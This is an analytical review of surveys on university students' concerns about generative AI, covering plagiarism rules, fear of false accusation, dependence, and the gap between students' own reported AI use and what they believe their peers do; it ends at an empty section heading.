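# Student concerns about generative AI and academic integrity in higher education: plagiarism, originality and over-dependence

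## What students worry about, and how studies measure it

Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, that produces text, code or images in response to a request. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and reached 100 million users within two months, and university students were among its most eager users. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon (2026), in *Impacts of AI in Higher Education*, cite surveys in which 57% of American undergraduates use AI every week and 88% of British undergraduates use it to help with assessed work. Many of these students fear that using it will get them into trouble, or that they will graduate having learned little.

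Generative AI can help students with almost any part of a course, including explaining a difficult concept, summarising a reading, writing practice questions, solving a maths problem or drafting an essay. Researchers distinguish augmentation, which means using AI to help one understand or improve, from automation, which means having it do the work. Yusuf Pisan, who teaches an introductory course on artificial intelligence at the University of Washington Bothell, reports in *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework* (2026) that language models can complete most of the assignments in such a course.

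The newest tools, known as agents, can also operate other software on a student's behalf. Staff at California's community colleges report agents that log in to Canvas, a widely used online teaching platform, and complete quizzes, discussion posts and assignments, according to California Virtual Campus' *Safeguarding Academic Integrity in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025). 404 Media's *What's the Point of School When AI Can Do Your Homework* describes a product called Einstein that offered this service in February 2026. Its developer took the website down after receiving a cease-and-desist letter from the company that owns Canvas, according to trade press coverage reproduced in UCLA Faculty Association's *Straws in Wind Part 272* (2026).

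It is harder to establish how students divide their time between augmentation and automation. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, analysed more than 570,000 student conversations from 18 days in 2025. It sorted them by whether the student asked outright or worked through the task in dialogue, and by whether the student wanted a problem solved or a piece of work produced. Each of the four combinations made up between 23% and 29% of the total. The economics blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2025) considers asking outright for a finished product the style most likely to be cheating, but a chat log does not show whether the student handed the product in. Computer science students were also overrepresented, making up 38.6% of the users but only 5.4% of American students, according to The Decoder's *Students delegate higher-level thinking to AI, Anthropic study finds*.

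### Five worries

Students worry about misconduct and false accusation, authorship, originality, loss of skill and dependence, and employability. The same student often has several of these worries. Walke and Föller (2026), in *Generative AI Usage of University Students*, interviewed eleven part-time students at a German distance-learning university in 2024 and 2025. That is far too few to show how common a worry is, but the interviews do show what the worries consist of.

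One interviewee was "extremely anxious" about using AI for seminar papers or a Master's thesis, for fear of being accused of plagiarism. The student thought this was a shame, since nobody objects when parents correct a student's wording. Walke and Föller connect the fear to unclear university guidelines, a common complaint elsewhere too. In *Exploring Student Perception on Gen AI Adoption in Higher Education* (2026), 43.9% of students named unclear rules on plagiarism or misconduct as a concern. Detectors, programs that estimate whether AI wrote a text, add to the fear. A detector with a false positive rate of 1% would wrongly flag ten of every thousand human-written essays as AI-written.

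Authorship means having done the thinking and writing behind a text and answering for it. Originality is how far a text's ideas and wording differ from those of others. A student who restates the textbook in her own words is the author of an unoriginal essay, while one who hands in a chatbot's essay may submit text that matches nothing in print but is not its author. Walke and Föller's interviewees used AI for translation, phrasing and ideas, and strongly disliked the thought of putting AI-written content into graded work. They were less sure when help becomes cheating. On originality, *Integrating Generative AI-enhanced Cognitive Systems in Higher Education* (2026) compares about 60 students with university staff and reports that the students worried more about losing their creativity.

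Those students also worried more than the staff about becoming dependent on AI. Dependence is reliance on AI that leaves a person less able or less willing to work without it. It differs from cognitive offloading, which is handing mental work to a tool such as a calculator and may do no real harm. Offloading can lead to dependence, but evidence is needed to show whether it does. One of the German interviewees often heard the advice to stop practising coding and practise writing prompts instead. This is sensible if AI will always be there to write the code, but risky if the job requires somebody to notice when the code is wrong. Teachers share the concern about dependence. In *Navigating the Ethical and Societal Impacts of Generative AI*, Mak, Clear and colleagues (2025) found that earlier reviews of AI in computing education had listed over-reliance and loss of skills among the risks.

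Students' concerns about employability give them mixed views of AI. The German interviewees expected workers who cannot use AI to be at a disadvantage, which is a reason to use it more, but they also feared that it would replace jobs and lower the value of a degree.

The survey figures do not rank these worries reliably. In *Prevalence, Devices Used, Reasons for Use, Trust, Barriers, and Challenges* (2025), 45.3% of students were concerned about job displacement, 44.2% about weaker critical thinking and 39.7% about depending too much on AI, while only 16.5% mentioned ethical dilemmas and academic integrity. The last figure does not show that few students worry about misconduct, because a student who fears a false accusation may well not think of that as a concern about "academic integrity". Some such students may instead be among the 27.8% concerned about a lack of clear ethical guidelines,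 but that figure also covers privacy and security.

### Plagiarism and unauthorised AI use

Plagiarism is presenting another person's words or ideas as one's own. Unauthorised AI use is using AI on assessed work in a way the course forbids. A student can commit either offence without the other. Copying a paragraph from a journal article without a citation is plagiarism, even if no AI is involved. Asking a chatbot to polish one's own essay in a course that bans AI is unauthorised use, even though every idea in the essay is the student's.

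The University of Kent's *Types of Academic Misconduct* lists reproducing someone else's work without acknowledgement separately from unauthorised use of AI, which the university defines as "Use of generative AI beyond the scope permitted for the specific assessment" or a failure to acknowledge AI use where the assessment allows it. A Kent student can therefore commit an offence by using a permitted tool in a permitted way without acknowledging it.

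Other universities classify AI misuse differently. The University of Bath's *Academic Integrity* (2025) guidance widens existing offences to cover it rather than listing it as a separate offence: plagiarism includes paraphrasing with an AI tool without acknowledgement, and collusion includes working with an AI tool on an assessment meant to be the student's sole work. The University of Oxford's *Plagiarism* page includes material generated wholly or partly by AI in its definition of plagiarism. Guidance from St Peter's College, Oxford quotes the university's student handbook, under which any unauthorised use of AI during assessment "constitutes cheating and plagiarism under University rules". Oxford also treats all AI use in assessment as unauthorised unless the department has said otherwise in advance. The student who polished an essay with a chatbot would therefore be classed as a plagiarist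 at Oxford but not at Kent, so counts of "plagiarism cases" from different universities may not be comparable.

The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the ombudsman for student complaints in England and Wales, says in its *Casework note* that universities may write a separate AI policy or build AI into their existing rules, as long as they make clear to students what is acceptable. In a misconduct case, the university has the burden of proof.

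Two of the OIA's cases show how much depends on evidence. In the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025), a student told examiners in an oral examination that AI had helped to write the dissertation. The university had asked students to declare any AI use on a form, and this student had not. The university gave a mark of zero, and the OIA rejected the student's complaint. In the second case, from the OIA's *Case Summaries*, the university said that the student had admitted using AI to translate and paraphrase texts, but the transcript contained no such admission. The student, whose first language was not English, had described using Google to find synonyms. The OIA found that the university had not shown what evidence led its panel to conclude that the student had misused AI.

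### Four kinds of evidence

**Self-report surveys** ask students what they do, think and fear. They are the most direct way to measure worries, which only students themselves can report, but they are much worse at measuring conduct. Social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make oneself look good, lowers the number of students who admit to anything embarrassing, even in anonymous surveys.

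A University of Chicago team, Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas, surveyed 338 undergraduates. About 60% said they used AI themselves, while the figure for their peers was about 90%. The University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use* attributes the gap to social desirability bias, and students in a follow-up survey did mention shame and not wanting to look incompetent. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, adds that students may overestimate how many others use AI because it is so visible on campus. It also reports the 90% as the share of respondents who believed that the average student uses AI. If 60% of students do use it, then the average student is a user and those respondents were right. The gap is good evidence that students feel uneasy about admitting to AI use, but weaker evidence of how many are hiding it.

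Researchers can get around the embarrassment of admitting to cheating with a list experiment. They randomly split respondents into two groups. One group sees, for example, four harmless statements, and the other sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I have used AI to cheat". Respondents report only how many statements are true of them, not which ones. If the first group averages 2.1 and the second 2.4, about 30% of the second group must have counted the sensitive statement. Nguyen and Goto, in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, used this method with Vietnamese undergraduates and found almost three times as much AI cheating as direct questions had revealed.

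**Records of grades or cases** do not depend on what students are willing to say, but they contain only what the institution noticed. The OIA says that its complaints data cannot show whether some AI use goes undetected. It also receives few AI-related complaints even though universities report rising numbers of cases, possibly because students who receive only a warning have little reason to complain. Grades can also be ambiguous, since a rise in homework marks may mean that students learned more or that AI did more of the homework.

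**Randomised experiments** deal with that ambiguity. Researchers assign students by chance to work with or without AI, so that the two groups should differ on average only in the tool. Everyone then takes an unaided test, meaning one without AI, to measure what they have learned. Because tests use different scales, researchers report effects as fractions of a standard deviation (SD), a measure of how spread out scores are, so that results can be compared between studies.

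Suppose that 200 students study the same topic, half of them with a chatbot. On the unaided test, the chatbot group averages 57 points and the other group 60, with a standard deviation (SD) of 15. The effect is −3 divided by 15, or −0.2 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student in the chatbot group would rank at about the 42nd percentile of the other group, instead of the 50th. If the chatbot group in another experiment scores 0.8 points lower on a 20-point test with an SD of 4, the effect is also −0.2 SD.

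An experiment can establish that AI caused a difference among the people and on the task it tested. But an hour in a laboratory does not represent a three-year degree well, and results from schoolchildren or adults paid to take part online may not apply to undergraduates.

**Difference-in-differences** studies compare the change over time in a group exposed to something with the change in a less exposed group. Researchers can use them when random assignment isn't possible. At a hypothetical university, for example, a study could compare changes in courses that set take-home essays, which AI can write, with changes in courses that set supervised exams, which it cannot.

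| Average mark | 2022 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-home essay courses | 70 | 76 | +6 |
| Supervised exam courses | 68 | 70 | +2 |
| Difference between the changes | | | +4 |

The essay marks rose by six points, but marks also rose by two points in courses where AI could not help, perhaps because markers grew more generous everywhere. The estimated effect of AI is the remaining four points. This estimate is valid only if marks in both kinds of course would have changed by the same amount without ChatGPT. If the essay courses had also adopted a more lenient marking scheme in 2023, the estimate would include the effect of that scheme. Researchers therefore check whether marks in the two groups followed similar trends in earlier years. Even a sound estimate applies only to the courses as a whole, and cannot identify which students used AI or whether they broke a rule.

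### Why findings from 2023 and 2024 date quickly

AI tools have changed a great deal. Everyone Walke and Föller interviewed in 2024 and 2025 named wrong or invented output as the main limit on AI, and some found ChatGPT unsatisfactory on multiple-choice tasks. By November 2025, California's community colleges were dealing with AI agents that could finish a quiz unaided. Students whose chatbot often makes mistakes have to check its answers, and may learn something by checking. As mistakes become rarer, students have less reason to check, but the chatbot's explanations also get better, so older studies could overstate or understate how current tools affect learning.

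Students' use of AI has changed as well, and so have the rules. Pisan's course did not mention AI in its 2023 policy and required students to use it in 2026. Once nearly everyone uses AI, researchers struggle to find a comparison group that does not, and findings about the early adopters of 2023 may not hold for students who started later because everyone else had. Experiments from those years are least reliable on questions that depend on how good the software is. Their findings about people, such as how much a student remembers of an essay she did not write, should stay valid for longer.

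## The HEPI surveys of UK undergraduates, 2024 to 2026

The Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a British think tank, has surveyed UK undergraduates about AI three times. *Provide or punish?* (Freeman, 2024) reports the first survey, for which UCAS, the university admissions service, polled 1,250 students in November 2023. The polling company Savanta ran the next two, questioning 1,041 full-time undergraduates in December 2024 and 1,054 in December 2025. The results appear in *Student Generative AI Survey 2025* (Freeman, 2025) and *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026). Each survey is named after its year of publication, so the 2026 survey describes students in December 2025.

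HEPI weighted the answers in the 2026 survey by gender, type of university and year of study, among other things. If a poll reaches too few men, for example, weighting makes each man's answer count for slightly more. The margin of error is about three percentage points, so when 42% of respondents give an answer, the figure for all full-time undergraduates probably lies between 39% and 45%. Because every poll has this error, a change from one year to the next is unlikely to be due to chance only if it exceeds about four points. The margin does not account for dishonest answers, or for the possibility that students who take online polls use AI more than other students.

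Comparisons with the 2024 survey need extra care because HEPI later changed both the pollster and the wording. The 2024 survey asked what students had used AI for since starting their degree, while later surveys asked only about the current academic year. The shorter period should lower the later figures, but HEPI also added more kinds of AI to the list, which should raise them.

Kortext, a company that sells AI study tools to universities, sponsored all three surveys and is named as an example in one of the answer options. This is a reason for caution about HEPI's recommendation that universities provide AI tools. It matters less for the questions about cheating and learning, where many of the answers are unfavourable to AI.

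### What students do and what they find acceptable

| Share of students who | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| have used any AI tool | 66% | 92% | 95% |
| have used generative AI to help with assessed work | 53% | 88% | 94% |
| have used it to explain concepts | 36% | 58% | 61% |
| find that acceptable | 66% | 63% | 58% |
| have put AI-generated text directly into assessed work | 3% | 8% | 12% |
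| find that acceptable | 3% | 6% | 15% |

The 95% is less impressive than it looks because "any AI tool" includes Google Translate, the spelling and grammar checker Grammarly and automatic captions on YouTube. The share of students using AI to generate text fell from 64% to 56% between the last two surveys, possibly because students had moved to more specialised tools. The 94% figure for assessed work is a better guide to AI use in studying, but HEPI asked what students had ever done, so it counts a student who once asked ChatGPT to explain a statistical test the same as one who uses it for every essay.

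Most of this use is fairly innocent. Explaining concepts was the most common use in 2026, followed by summarising an article (49%), suggesting ideas for research (40%) and structuring thoughts (39%). A quarter of students had used AI to write text that they then edited and put into assessed work.

The 12% of students who had put AI-generated text directly into their work are the group closest to cheating, and their share has quadrupled in two years. The comparable figure for 2025 is 8%. The 18% in the summary of that year's survey is the share who had edited AI-generated text with a digital tool. The 12% is not a measure of misconduct, because some courses now allow or require students to use AI in assessments, as Stephenson and Armstrong point out, and some students who broke the rules will not have admitted it to a pollster.

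Opinion of submitting unedited AI text has changed even faster than behaviour. In 2025 slightly more students had done it than thought it acceptable, which Freeman took as a sign that a few were doing something they were not comfortable with. By 2026 the share who found it acceptable had more than doubled, and it now exceeds the share who have done it. Approval of using AI to explain concepts has meanwhile fallen. HEPI asked students to tick the uses they would "typically" consider acceptable, and 42% left this one unticked. It is unlikely that all of them think it wrong, particularly when 61% of students have done something of the kind. Some may have been unsure or answered in haste.

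### The benefits students report

Students most often say they use AI to improve the quality of their work (47% in 2026), to save time (45%) and to get instant support (38%). In 2025, saving time was slightly ahead, at 51%. Stephenson and Armstrong say the reason for the fall since then is unclear, but suggest that students may be growing more sceptical as they get used to AI.

Far fewer students say they learn more with AI than without it (19% in 2026 and 20% in 2025). Students are more than twice as likely to say that AI makes their work better. HEPI did not ask what they meant by better work, which could be a clearer argument or just a higher mark.

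The 2026 survey report describes a study in which medical students diagnosed virtual patients with or without an AI tool and with or without feedback. Students who had both the tool and feedback from lecturers did best. Those who had only the tool scored lowest but were the most confident. Stephenson and Armstrong give no sample size or scores, so this is limited evidence, but it is a reason not to treat students' belief that AI improves their work as proof that it does.

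In HEPI's 2026 survey, 49% of students said that generative AI had made their overall student experience better, 16% said worse and 35% said that it had made no significant difference. Students who were pleased with AI often mentioned that it answers at any hour. One liked being able to ask questions "without judgement" and as often as necessary. Another used AI to summarise dense readings and draft outlines, and spent the time saved on critical analysis.

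Stephenson and Armstrong describe these and other results as signs of a "somewhat polarised" landscape, and Times Higher Education used the word in its headline, *‘Near universal’ student AI use leading to ‘polarised views’* (2026). But only 9% of students said that AI had made their experience significantly better and 3% significantly worse, so most hold moderate opinions or none.

### The worries

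In 2025 HEPI began asking students which reasons, if any, made them less likely to use AI for their studies. They could tick as many as they liked.

| Reason for using AI less | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The university might accuse me of cheating | 53% | 42% |
| False results, or "hallucinations" | 51% | 35% |
| Biased results | 37% | 32% |
| My university discourages or bans AI | 31% | 21% |
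| Environmental impact | 15% | 23% |
| I will learn more without AI | 18% | 20% |
| Unfair to students who do not use AI | 21% | 19% |

Being accused of cheating was the most common worry in both years, but the share of students who chose it fell by 11 percentage points. The share who chose false results fell by 16 points. Both falls are too large to put down to chance, although the questionnaire may explain part of them. HEPI added three reasons to the list in 2026, including a belief that the benefits of AI are oversold, but students ticked just under three reasons each in both years, so some ticks may have moved from old reasons to new ones. However, ticks for the old reasons fell by about 15% overall, compared with 21% for accusations of cheating and 31% for false results, so these two worries do seem to have eased.

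Students probably worry less about false results because the tools have improved and students know them better. In 2024, 35% of students who used generative AI could not say how often it made things up, and a year later that share had fallen to 12%. Students may worry less about accusations because universities have become more accepting of AI. In 2026, 36% of students said their university encourages them to use it, up from 28%.

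Stephenson and Armstrong are reluctant to conclude that students have become less afraid of punishment, because so many wrote anxious comments. But a fall of 11 points among a thousand students is stronger evidence than comments from a few of them. Fewer students are probably worried now, though some are still very worried.

HEPI's wording, "Being accused of cheating by my institution", covers fair accusations as well as false ones. A student in the 2025 survey enjoyed working with AI but admitted, "I do get scared I'll get caught". A student in the 2026 survey described a "constant worry that my work will flag AI detection" despite never having used AI to write an assignment. Both would presumably choose the same survey answer, but a university should respond to them quite differently.

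Unclear rules can't fully explain students' fear of accusation. In 2025, 80% of students agreed their university had a clear policy on AI in assessments, up from 63% the year before, but 53% named accusation as a reason for using AI less. Students who know the rules can still fear that a detector will wrongly flag their work, as sometimes happens. Some may also have called a policy clear without knowing how it applies to them. One student complained that staff "dance around the subject", treating AI use as misconduct while lecturers say they use it themselves.

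In 2025, 59% of women worried about an accusation, compared with 45% of men. Freeman notes that women were also more likely to say that their university discourages or bans AI, perhaps because they take different courses. If so, some of the difference reflects the rules women face rather than greater anxiety.

In the 2024 survey, HEPI asked students whether anyone had wrongly accused them of using prohibited AI tools on assessed work. Only 1.7% said yes, about 20 people, and 95% said no. Freeman called the number of such cases "vanishingly small", which seems too relaxed. At a university with 20,000 undergraduates, 1.7% would be 340 students, and the survey took place only a year after ChatGPT appeared. Some students who broke the rules may have claimed to be innocent, while others may not have wanted to mention an accusation. The figure shows that false accusations were rare in 2023, but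 not so rare that it was unreasonable for students to worry about them. Neither later report gives a comparable figure.

### In the students' own words

HEPI invited students to explain why AI had made their experience better or worse. The complaints come mostly from the 16% who said it was worse, about 170 people. Stephenson and Armstrong sort the comments into themes and say roughly how common each theme was, but give no counts.

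Several students feared being falsely accused of using AI. One avoided certain words in essays in case they looked AI-generated, so the fear affects even the writing of students who do not use AI. Another said that "people with good literacy skills often get accused of AI".

A few students thought that AI was unfair on those who do their own work. "They're scoring higher for not even doing their own work," one wrote of classmates who used it in essays. The 19% who ticked "not fair to other students who do not use AI" on HEPI's list were giving a reason to hold back from using AI themselves, whereas these commenters resented other people's use of it. HEPI's list has no option for that complaint, even though 42% of students think that AI-generated content would get a good grade in their subject.

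Comments about losing skills were more common than those about accusation. One student wrote, "I'm not using my brain at all". Others said that AI had made them lazy or less likely to do independent research, and one blamed it for lower grades. These students were mostly describing harm they believed AI had already done to their own thinking, rather than predicting harm to their generation. They could be wrong about the cause, since a student whose grades have dropped has a reason to look for something to blame, but tick-box questions alone would not have shown how personal this worry is.

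Some students wrote about feeling isolated because they now ask a chatbot instead of going to the library or talking to classmates. A few feared for their careers, including a student of concept art, the design work behind films and games.

### The gap in teaching

Many students worry that they are not learning enough *about* AI. In the 2026 survey, 68% agreed it is essential to understand and use generative AI effectively to thrive in today's world, but only 48% said their teaching staff help them develop AI skills for their future career.

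The share of students who think AI skills are essential but do not report receiving help could be anywhere from 20% to 52%. It equals the 20-point gap only if every student who receives help also thinks the skills are essential, and it is larger if some of them do not. HEPI could have given the exact figure by reporting how many students gave each combination of answers.

Arts and humanities students were the least likely to say that staff help them, but also the most likely to disagree that AI skills are essential (21%, against 8% of health students), so some of them may not mind the lack of teaching. Students who think AI skills are essential do not necessarily fear unemployment, and surveys about careers would be a better measure of that fear.

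### Do students elsewhere say the same?

The closest comparison is an Australian project in which researchers from four universities surveyed more than 8,000 of their students in 2024 and held 20 focus groups with 79 students. The universities' education leaders sponsored it, according to *GenAI's been disruptive for students too*, published by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS), one of the four. Buckingham Shum and Girdler, writing for UTS, report that 83% of the students used AI for their studies and 91% were concerned about breaking the rules. About 40% said they had used AI in assessments when they were not supposed to. Only 32% thought their university gave them enough guidance to use AI effectively in their studies, and 23% thought it gave them enough for their future profession.

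The Australian students therefore shared British students' worries about misconduct and a lack of teaching. The Australian researchers asked about concern, while HEPI asked what makes students use AI less, and many students worry about a rule without changing what they do. The 91% therefore doesn't show that Australians are twice as anxious as the British. Future Campus' headline, *40% cheat, 91% worried about being caught for AI use*, also changes the meaning of the figure, since a student who has broken no rule can still worry about doing so by accident. The same article reports that 71% of the students believed AI increases cheating.

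In the United States, Gallup surveyed 3,801 students in October 2025, of whom 2,368 were studying for a bachelor's degree and the rest for a two-year associate degree. They came from an online panel of people who had volunteered to take surveys. Gallup's *AI Is Routine for College Students, Despite Campus Limits* reports benefits similar to those in HEPI's surveys. Among students who used AI at least monthly, nearly nine in ten said that understanding complex material was an important reason, and nearly as many said the same of saving time and getting better grades.

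American students' reasons for avoiding AI look different. Ethical concerns came first, followed by school policies that discourage or ban it. However, Gallup put this question only to students who rarely or never used AI, while HEPI asked everyone, so Gallup's group includes a larger share of people who have decided against AI on principle. American students also face stricter rules, or think they do. In all, 42% said that their school discourages AI and another 11% said that it prohibits it.

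A South African survey found less worry about integrity than about the worth of a degree. For *Ethics in the age of generative AI*, Pramjeeth (2026) invited 40,000 students at five private institutions to answer an online questionnaire in October 2024, and 1,866 did. Only 33.1% were very concerned about the ethics and integrity of their own AI use, and 53.2% chose the neutral answer, but 74.8% agreed at least somewhat that over-reliance on AI would harm the validity of their qualification. That statement is hard to reject, because "over-reliance" already means relying on something too much. Fewer than 5% of those invited replied, and Pramjeeth acknowledges that students interested in AI may have been more likely to do so.

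Students in all these countries find AI useful and have some worries about misconduct, skills or the value of their degree. The ranking of these worries differs between surveys, but the questions differ too, so we can't tell whether British students are more afraid of being accused of misconduct than South African students.

### What a list of worries cannot show

*Prevalence, Devices Used, Reasons for Use, Trust, Barriers, and Challenges* reports that only 16.5% of 532 students at a state university in the Philippines chose ethical dilemmas and academic integrity, but 71.2% of the same students chose plagiarism when asked specifically about ethical concerns. Their views on cheating presumably did not change between the two questions, so the difference shows how much the answers depend on the options listed. One list also included data privacy and misinformation, while the other included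 weaker critical thinking and dependence.

HEPI's list has similar gaps. It has no option for losing skills or for jobs. The closest option to losing skills, "I will learn more if I do not use AI", is milder than "I'm not using my brain at all". Accusation ranks first among the worries HEPI listed, but students may have greater worries that the list left out.

A ticked box also doesn't show how strong a worry is. In 2026, 94% of students had used generative AI for assessed work, so even if all of the other 6% ticked the box about accusation, at least 36% of all students feared an accusation and had used AI for assessed work anyway. Some of them may have had only an occasional doubt before submitting their work, while others may have lost sleep. HEPI could have measured the strength of each worry by asking students to rate it from one to ten, or to say what they had given up because of it.

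A poll also cannot establish whether a worry is true. In the 2026 survey, 19% of students gave learning more with AI as a reason to use it, and 20% gave learning more without it as a reason to hold back. Each group may be right about its own members, who may study different subjects or use AI in different ways. Or one group may be wrong, because students can easily mistake following a chatbot's clear explanation for being able to reproduce it. Only testing students without AI could determine which explanation is correct.

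## The 2026 Dartmouth survey: what students do and what they think others do

HEPI's list of worries had no option for students who resent other people's use of AI. In 2026, Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon, of Dartmouth College's economics department, asked American students about this directly. They wanted to know how students use AI, how they think their peers use it, and whether the result is fair.

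The survey covered three groups and reported each one separately. The first was 1,201 Dartmouth undergraduates, about a quarter of the student body, who were each offered a $20 gift card. The second was 332 students who had a place at Dartmouth but had not yet arrived. The third was a national sample of 1,003 students at four-year colleges, drawn in September 2026 from the panel of College Pulse, a survey company, and weighted to represent American students.

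Both samples have weaknesses. Women make up 56% and international students 26% of the Dartmouth undergraduates who answered, compared with 50% and 13% of those enrolled. The researchers did not weight the Dartmouth answers to correct for this. Only 4% of the national sample, about 40 people, study arts and humanities. At Dartmouth, 48% of arts and humanities students say AI deepens understanding, compared with 70% of science students, so the national figures may overstate how favourably students view AI.

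### The gap between self and peers

Dartmouth (2026) published the main results online, and *Students Say They Don’t Use AI in Harmful Ways, but Peers Do* (Whitford, 2026) reported several more. The figures below are for the national sample.

| Use of AI | Say they do it | Say their peers do it | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasting AI text into assignments with little editing | 8% | 50% | 42 |
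| Getting problem-set answers without taking time to understand them | 11% | 49% | 38 |
| Drafting essays | 23% | 54% | 31 |
| Summarising readings | 39% | 60% | 21 |
| Outlining papers or projects | 35% | 50% | 15 |
| Explaining difficult concepts | 61% | 58% | −3 |

Dartmouth undergraduates report using AI less than they think their peers do. The gap is widest for the uses that most resemble cheating and small for the most respectable one, explaining concepts. Only 17.0% say they draft essays with AI, but they put the figure for their peers at 63.4%. For explaining concepts, the figures are 66.4% and 72.3%, according to Contractor and Reyes (2026) in *Generative AI in Higher Education*.

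It is unclear what the peer figures measure. Dartmouth describes the 50% as the share of students who think their peers paste AI text, whereas Contractor and Reyes treat such figures as students' estimates of how many peers do it. On Dartmouth's description, a student who had just one such classmate in mind could truthfully have said yes. If 8% of students paste AI text, someone who knows ten classmates well has a 57% chance of knowing at least one who does, so a peer figure of 50% would be compatible with everyone answering honestly.

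Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon concede that students may be reporting "the single worst observed behavior" among their peers. They reply, fairly convincingly, that students' answers about themselves and about their peers match well on other questions. Since 61% of students use AI to explain concepts, almost everybody with ten classmates must know someone who does, yet only 58% said their peers did. Students were apparently not saying yes whenever they could think of one example. But cheating may be easier to notice and remember than a classmate asking ChatGPT about a theorem, so the reply doesn't settle the matter.

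### Fairness and pressure

In both the Dartmouth and national samples, 70% say that AI has made take-home work unfair. This complaint is as much about the assessment as about classmates. When some students write an essay over a weekend and others generate one in a minute, their marks are no longer comparable. In *How AI is Impacting College Students Like Me*, Kaufman (2026) complains that AI "tilts the playing field" against students who want to use college for intellectual exploration. The College Fix, a news site about American campuses, reports another survey in which 73% of students in the United States and Canada worried that AI would give some people an unfair advantage.

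Some students feel they have to use AI because their peers do. This was true of 39% of the national sample and 40% of Dartmouth undergraduates, but only 14% of incoming Dartmouth students. The gap between the two Dartmouth groups is not good evidence that a few months at Dartmouth increase the pressure, because the incoming students answered a version of the survey written for people who had just left high school, and 23% of them said that no class at their school had permitted AI.

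Rules alone do not remove the unfairness. In Contractor and Reyes's survey of Middlebury College students, some objected to AI bans because students who obey them lose out to those who use AI secretly.

### Are students hiding their own use?

The simplest explanation of the gap is that students lie about their own AI use but answer truthfully about their classmates'. A student who would be ashamed to admit to pasting AI text risks nothing by saying that classmates do it. If both answers describe the same student body, their averages should match, and any difference would show how much students are hiding.

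The University of Chicago study relies on this reasoning. About 60% of undergraduates said they used AI, and about 90% said the average student did. Those two figures could both be true, but the answers to a second question are harder to reconcile. When asked how many days a week they and a typical friend used AI, students most often answered zero to one for themselves, while the median answer for the friend was four to five, as Imas explained in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025).

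The researchers then showed the 60% and the 90% to a separate group of 98 undergraduates and asked them to explain the difference. In replies quoted by The Hechinger Report, students said that admitting to AI use was like admitting to being "lazy" or "not able to complete coursework independently", and one mentioned the fear of expulsion. Imas concludes that the true figure is close to 90%. Imas adds that ChatGPT is open on laptops all over the lecture room, but doesn't know what the students are doing with it.

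The follow-up is good evidence that students find AI use shameful, but weaker evidence that shame explains the whole gap, because the 98 were guessing at other people's motives. One of them took the opposite view, that a few heavy users make everyone else think AI use is universal. Imas also acknowledges that nobody can be sure without a record of what students do on their computers.

*Stuck in a Spiral* (2026) also reports interviews with 19 computing students, most of whom hid their AI use from classmates and instructors, for example by closing tabs or dimming the screen. Eight were comfortable telling close friends or people who already used AI openly. Students who hide their use in person may well underreport it in a survey, even though an anonymous survey carries less risk.

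If half of American students paste AI text into their assignments, as students in the Dartmouth survey suspect, and 8% admit it, then five out of six who do it denied it. The list experiment by Nguyen and Goto in Vietnam found almost three times as much AI cheating as direct questions did. According to The Cheat Sheet's *Research*, a newsletter article about academic misconduct, Australian researchers found that two and a half times as many students admitted to handing in ghost-written assignments when they had an incentive to be truthful. Multiplying 8% by these factors gives 20% to 24%, far more than students admit but less than half of what they suspect.

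This calculation is rough because its multipliers come from other countries and other questions. Applied to essay drafts, it would more than close the gap, but students are probably less ashamed of an AI draft than of pasted text and so less likely to hide it.

Even so, it is unsafe to treat the whole gap as dishonesty. *Measuring Changes in Instructor Class Design and Student Learning* (Potasznik and Haehn, 2026) does so in a study at the University of Massachusetts Boston. It subtracts students' reports of their own AI use from their estimates of their peers' use and calls the result an "underreporting index", which counts every mistaken guess about a classmate as dishonesty.

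### Or overestimating everybody else?

Students can't see most of what their peers do, so they notice ChatGPT on screens but not the essays classmates write alone. The Hechinger Report compares this with research showing that students often overestimate how much their peers drink, use drugs and have casual sex.

The best evidence that students can judge their peers accurately comes from Middlebury, a small liberal arts college in Vermont. Contractor and Reyes emailed all of its students between December 2024 and February 2025, and 739 of 2,760 responded. On average, 474 of the respondents guessed that 64.5% of their peers regularly used generative AI for schoolwork, and 62.0% of the same group reported using it at least occasionally. The difference is only 2.5 points, which suggests there was little lying or exaggeration.

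However, the guess was about "regular" use for schoolwork, while the question about students' own use covered the whole semester and could include use unrelated to their courses. Contractor and Reyes counted use as regular if students reported it "occasionally" (a few times a month) or more often, and the match between the guess and reported use depends on that choice. In their full sample, 82.7% had used AI at all during the semester and only 36.9% used it at least a few times a week. Middlebury students underestimated their peers' use if any use counts as regular, but overestimated it badly if regular means at least a few times a week.

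*A Scaffolded GenAI Lab* has the same difficulty.

*A Scaffolded GenAI Lab in Early Undergraduate CS* (2025) reports a 2024 survey in which 75% of computing students used AI for homework at least occasionally, but only 32% used it moderately or very often. About 85% thought that at least half of their peers used it, and 50% thought that at least three-quarters did. Half of the students therefore underestimated their peers' use if occasional use counts, but most overestimated it if only moderate or frequent use does. *Insights from Social Shaping Theory* (2024), a study of 148 students on a programming course, found that students thought their peers used AI much more than the class reported.

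Middlebury's near match is also consistent with the Dartmouth gap. Contractor and Reyes asked about peers' use of AI in general, which most students find respectable enough to admit to, and Dartmouth students also judged fairly accurately how many of their peers use AI to explain concepts. The Middlebury survey does not report both students' own use and their estimates of peers' use for pasting text or copying answers.

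Students probably under-report their own misuse and overestimate other people's. Contractor and Reyes cite a survey, designed to reduce social desirability bias, which estimated that 16% of university students had used AI in an exam or assignment without saying so. That is twice the 8% who admit to pasting in the American sample and about a third of the 50% who suspect others of it, though undeclared use and pasting differ. Even indirect methods can miss some cheating. A researcher on an American survey from spring 2024 told Kapoor, in an interview for the University of California, that its figures were conservative, partly because students had to recognise that their use was not allowed.

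Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon asked students about their peers first and then about themselves. This order could have made it easier for students to admit to something that "everyone" does, or tempted them to present themselves as the exception.

### How a mistaken belief spreads AI use

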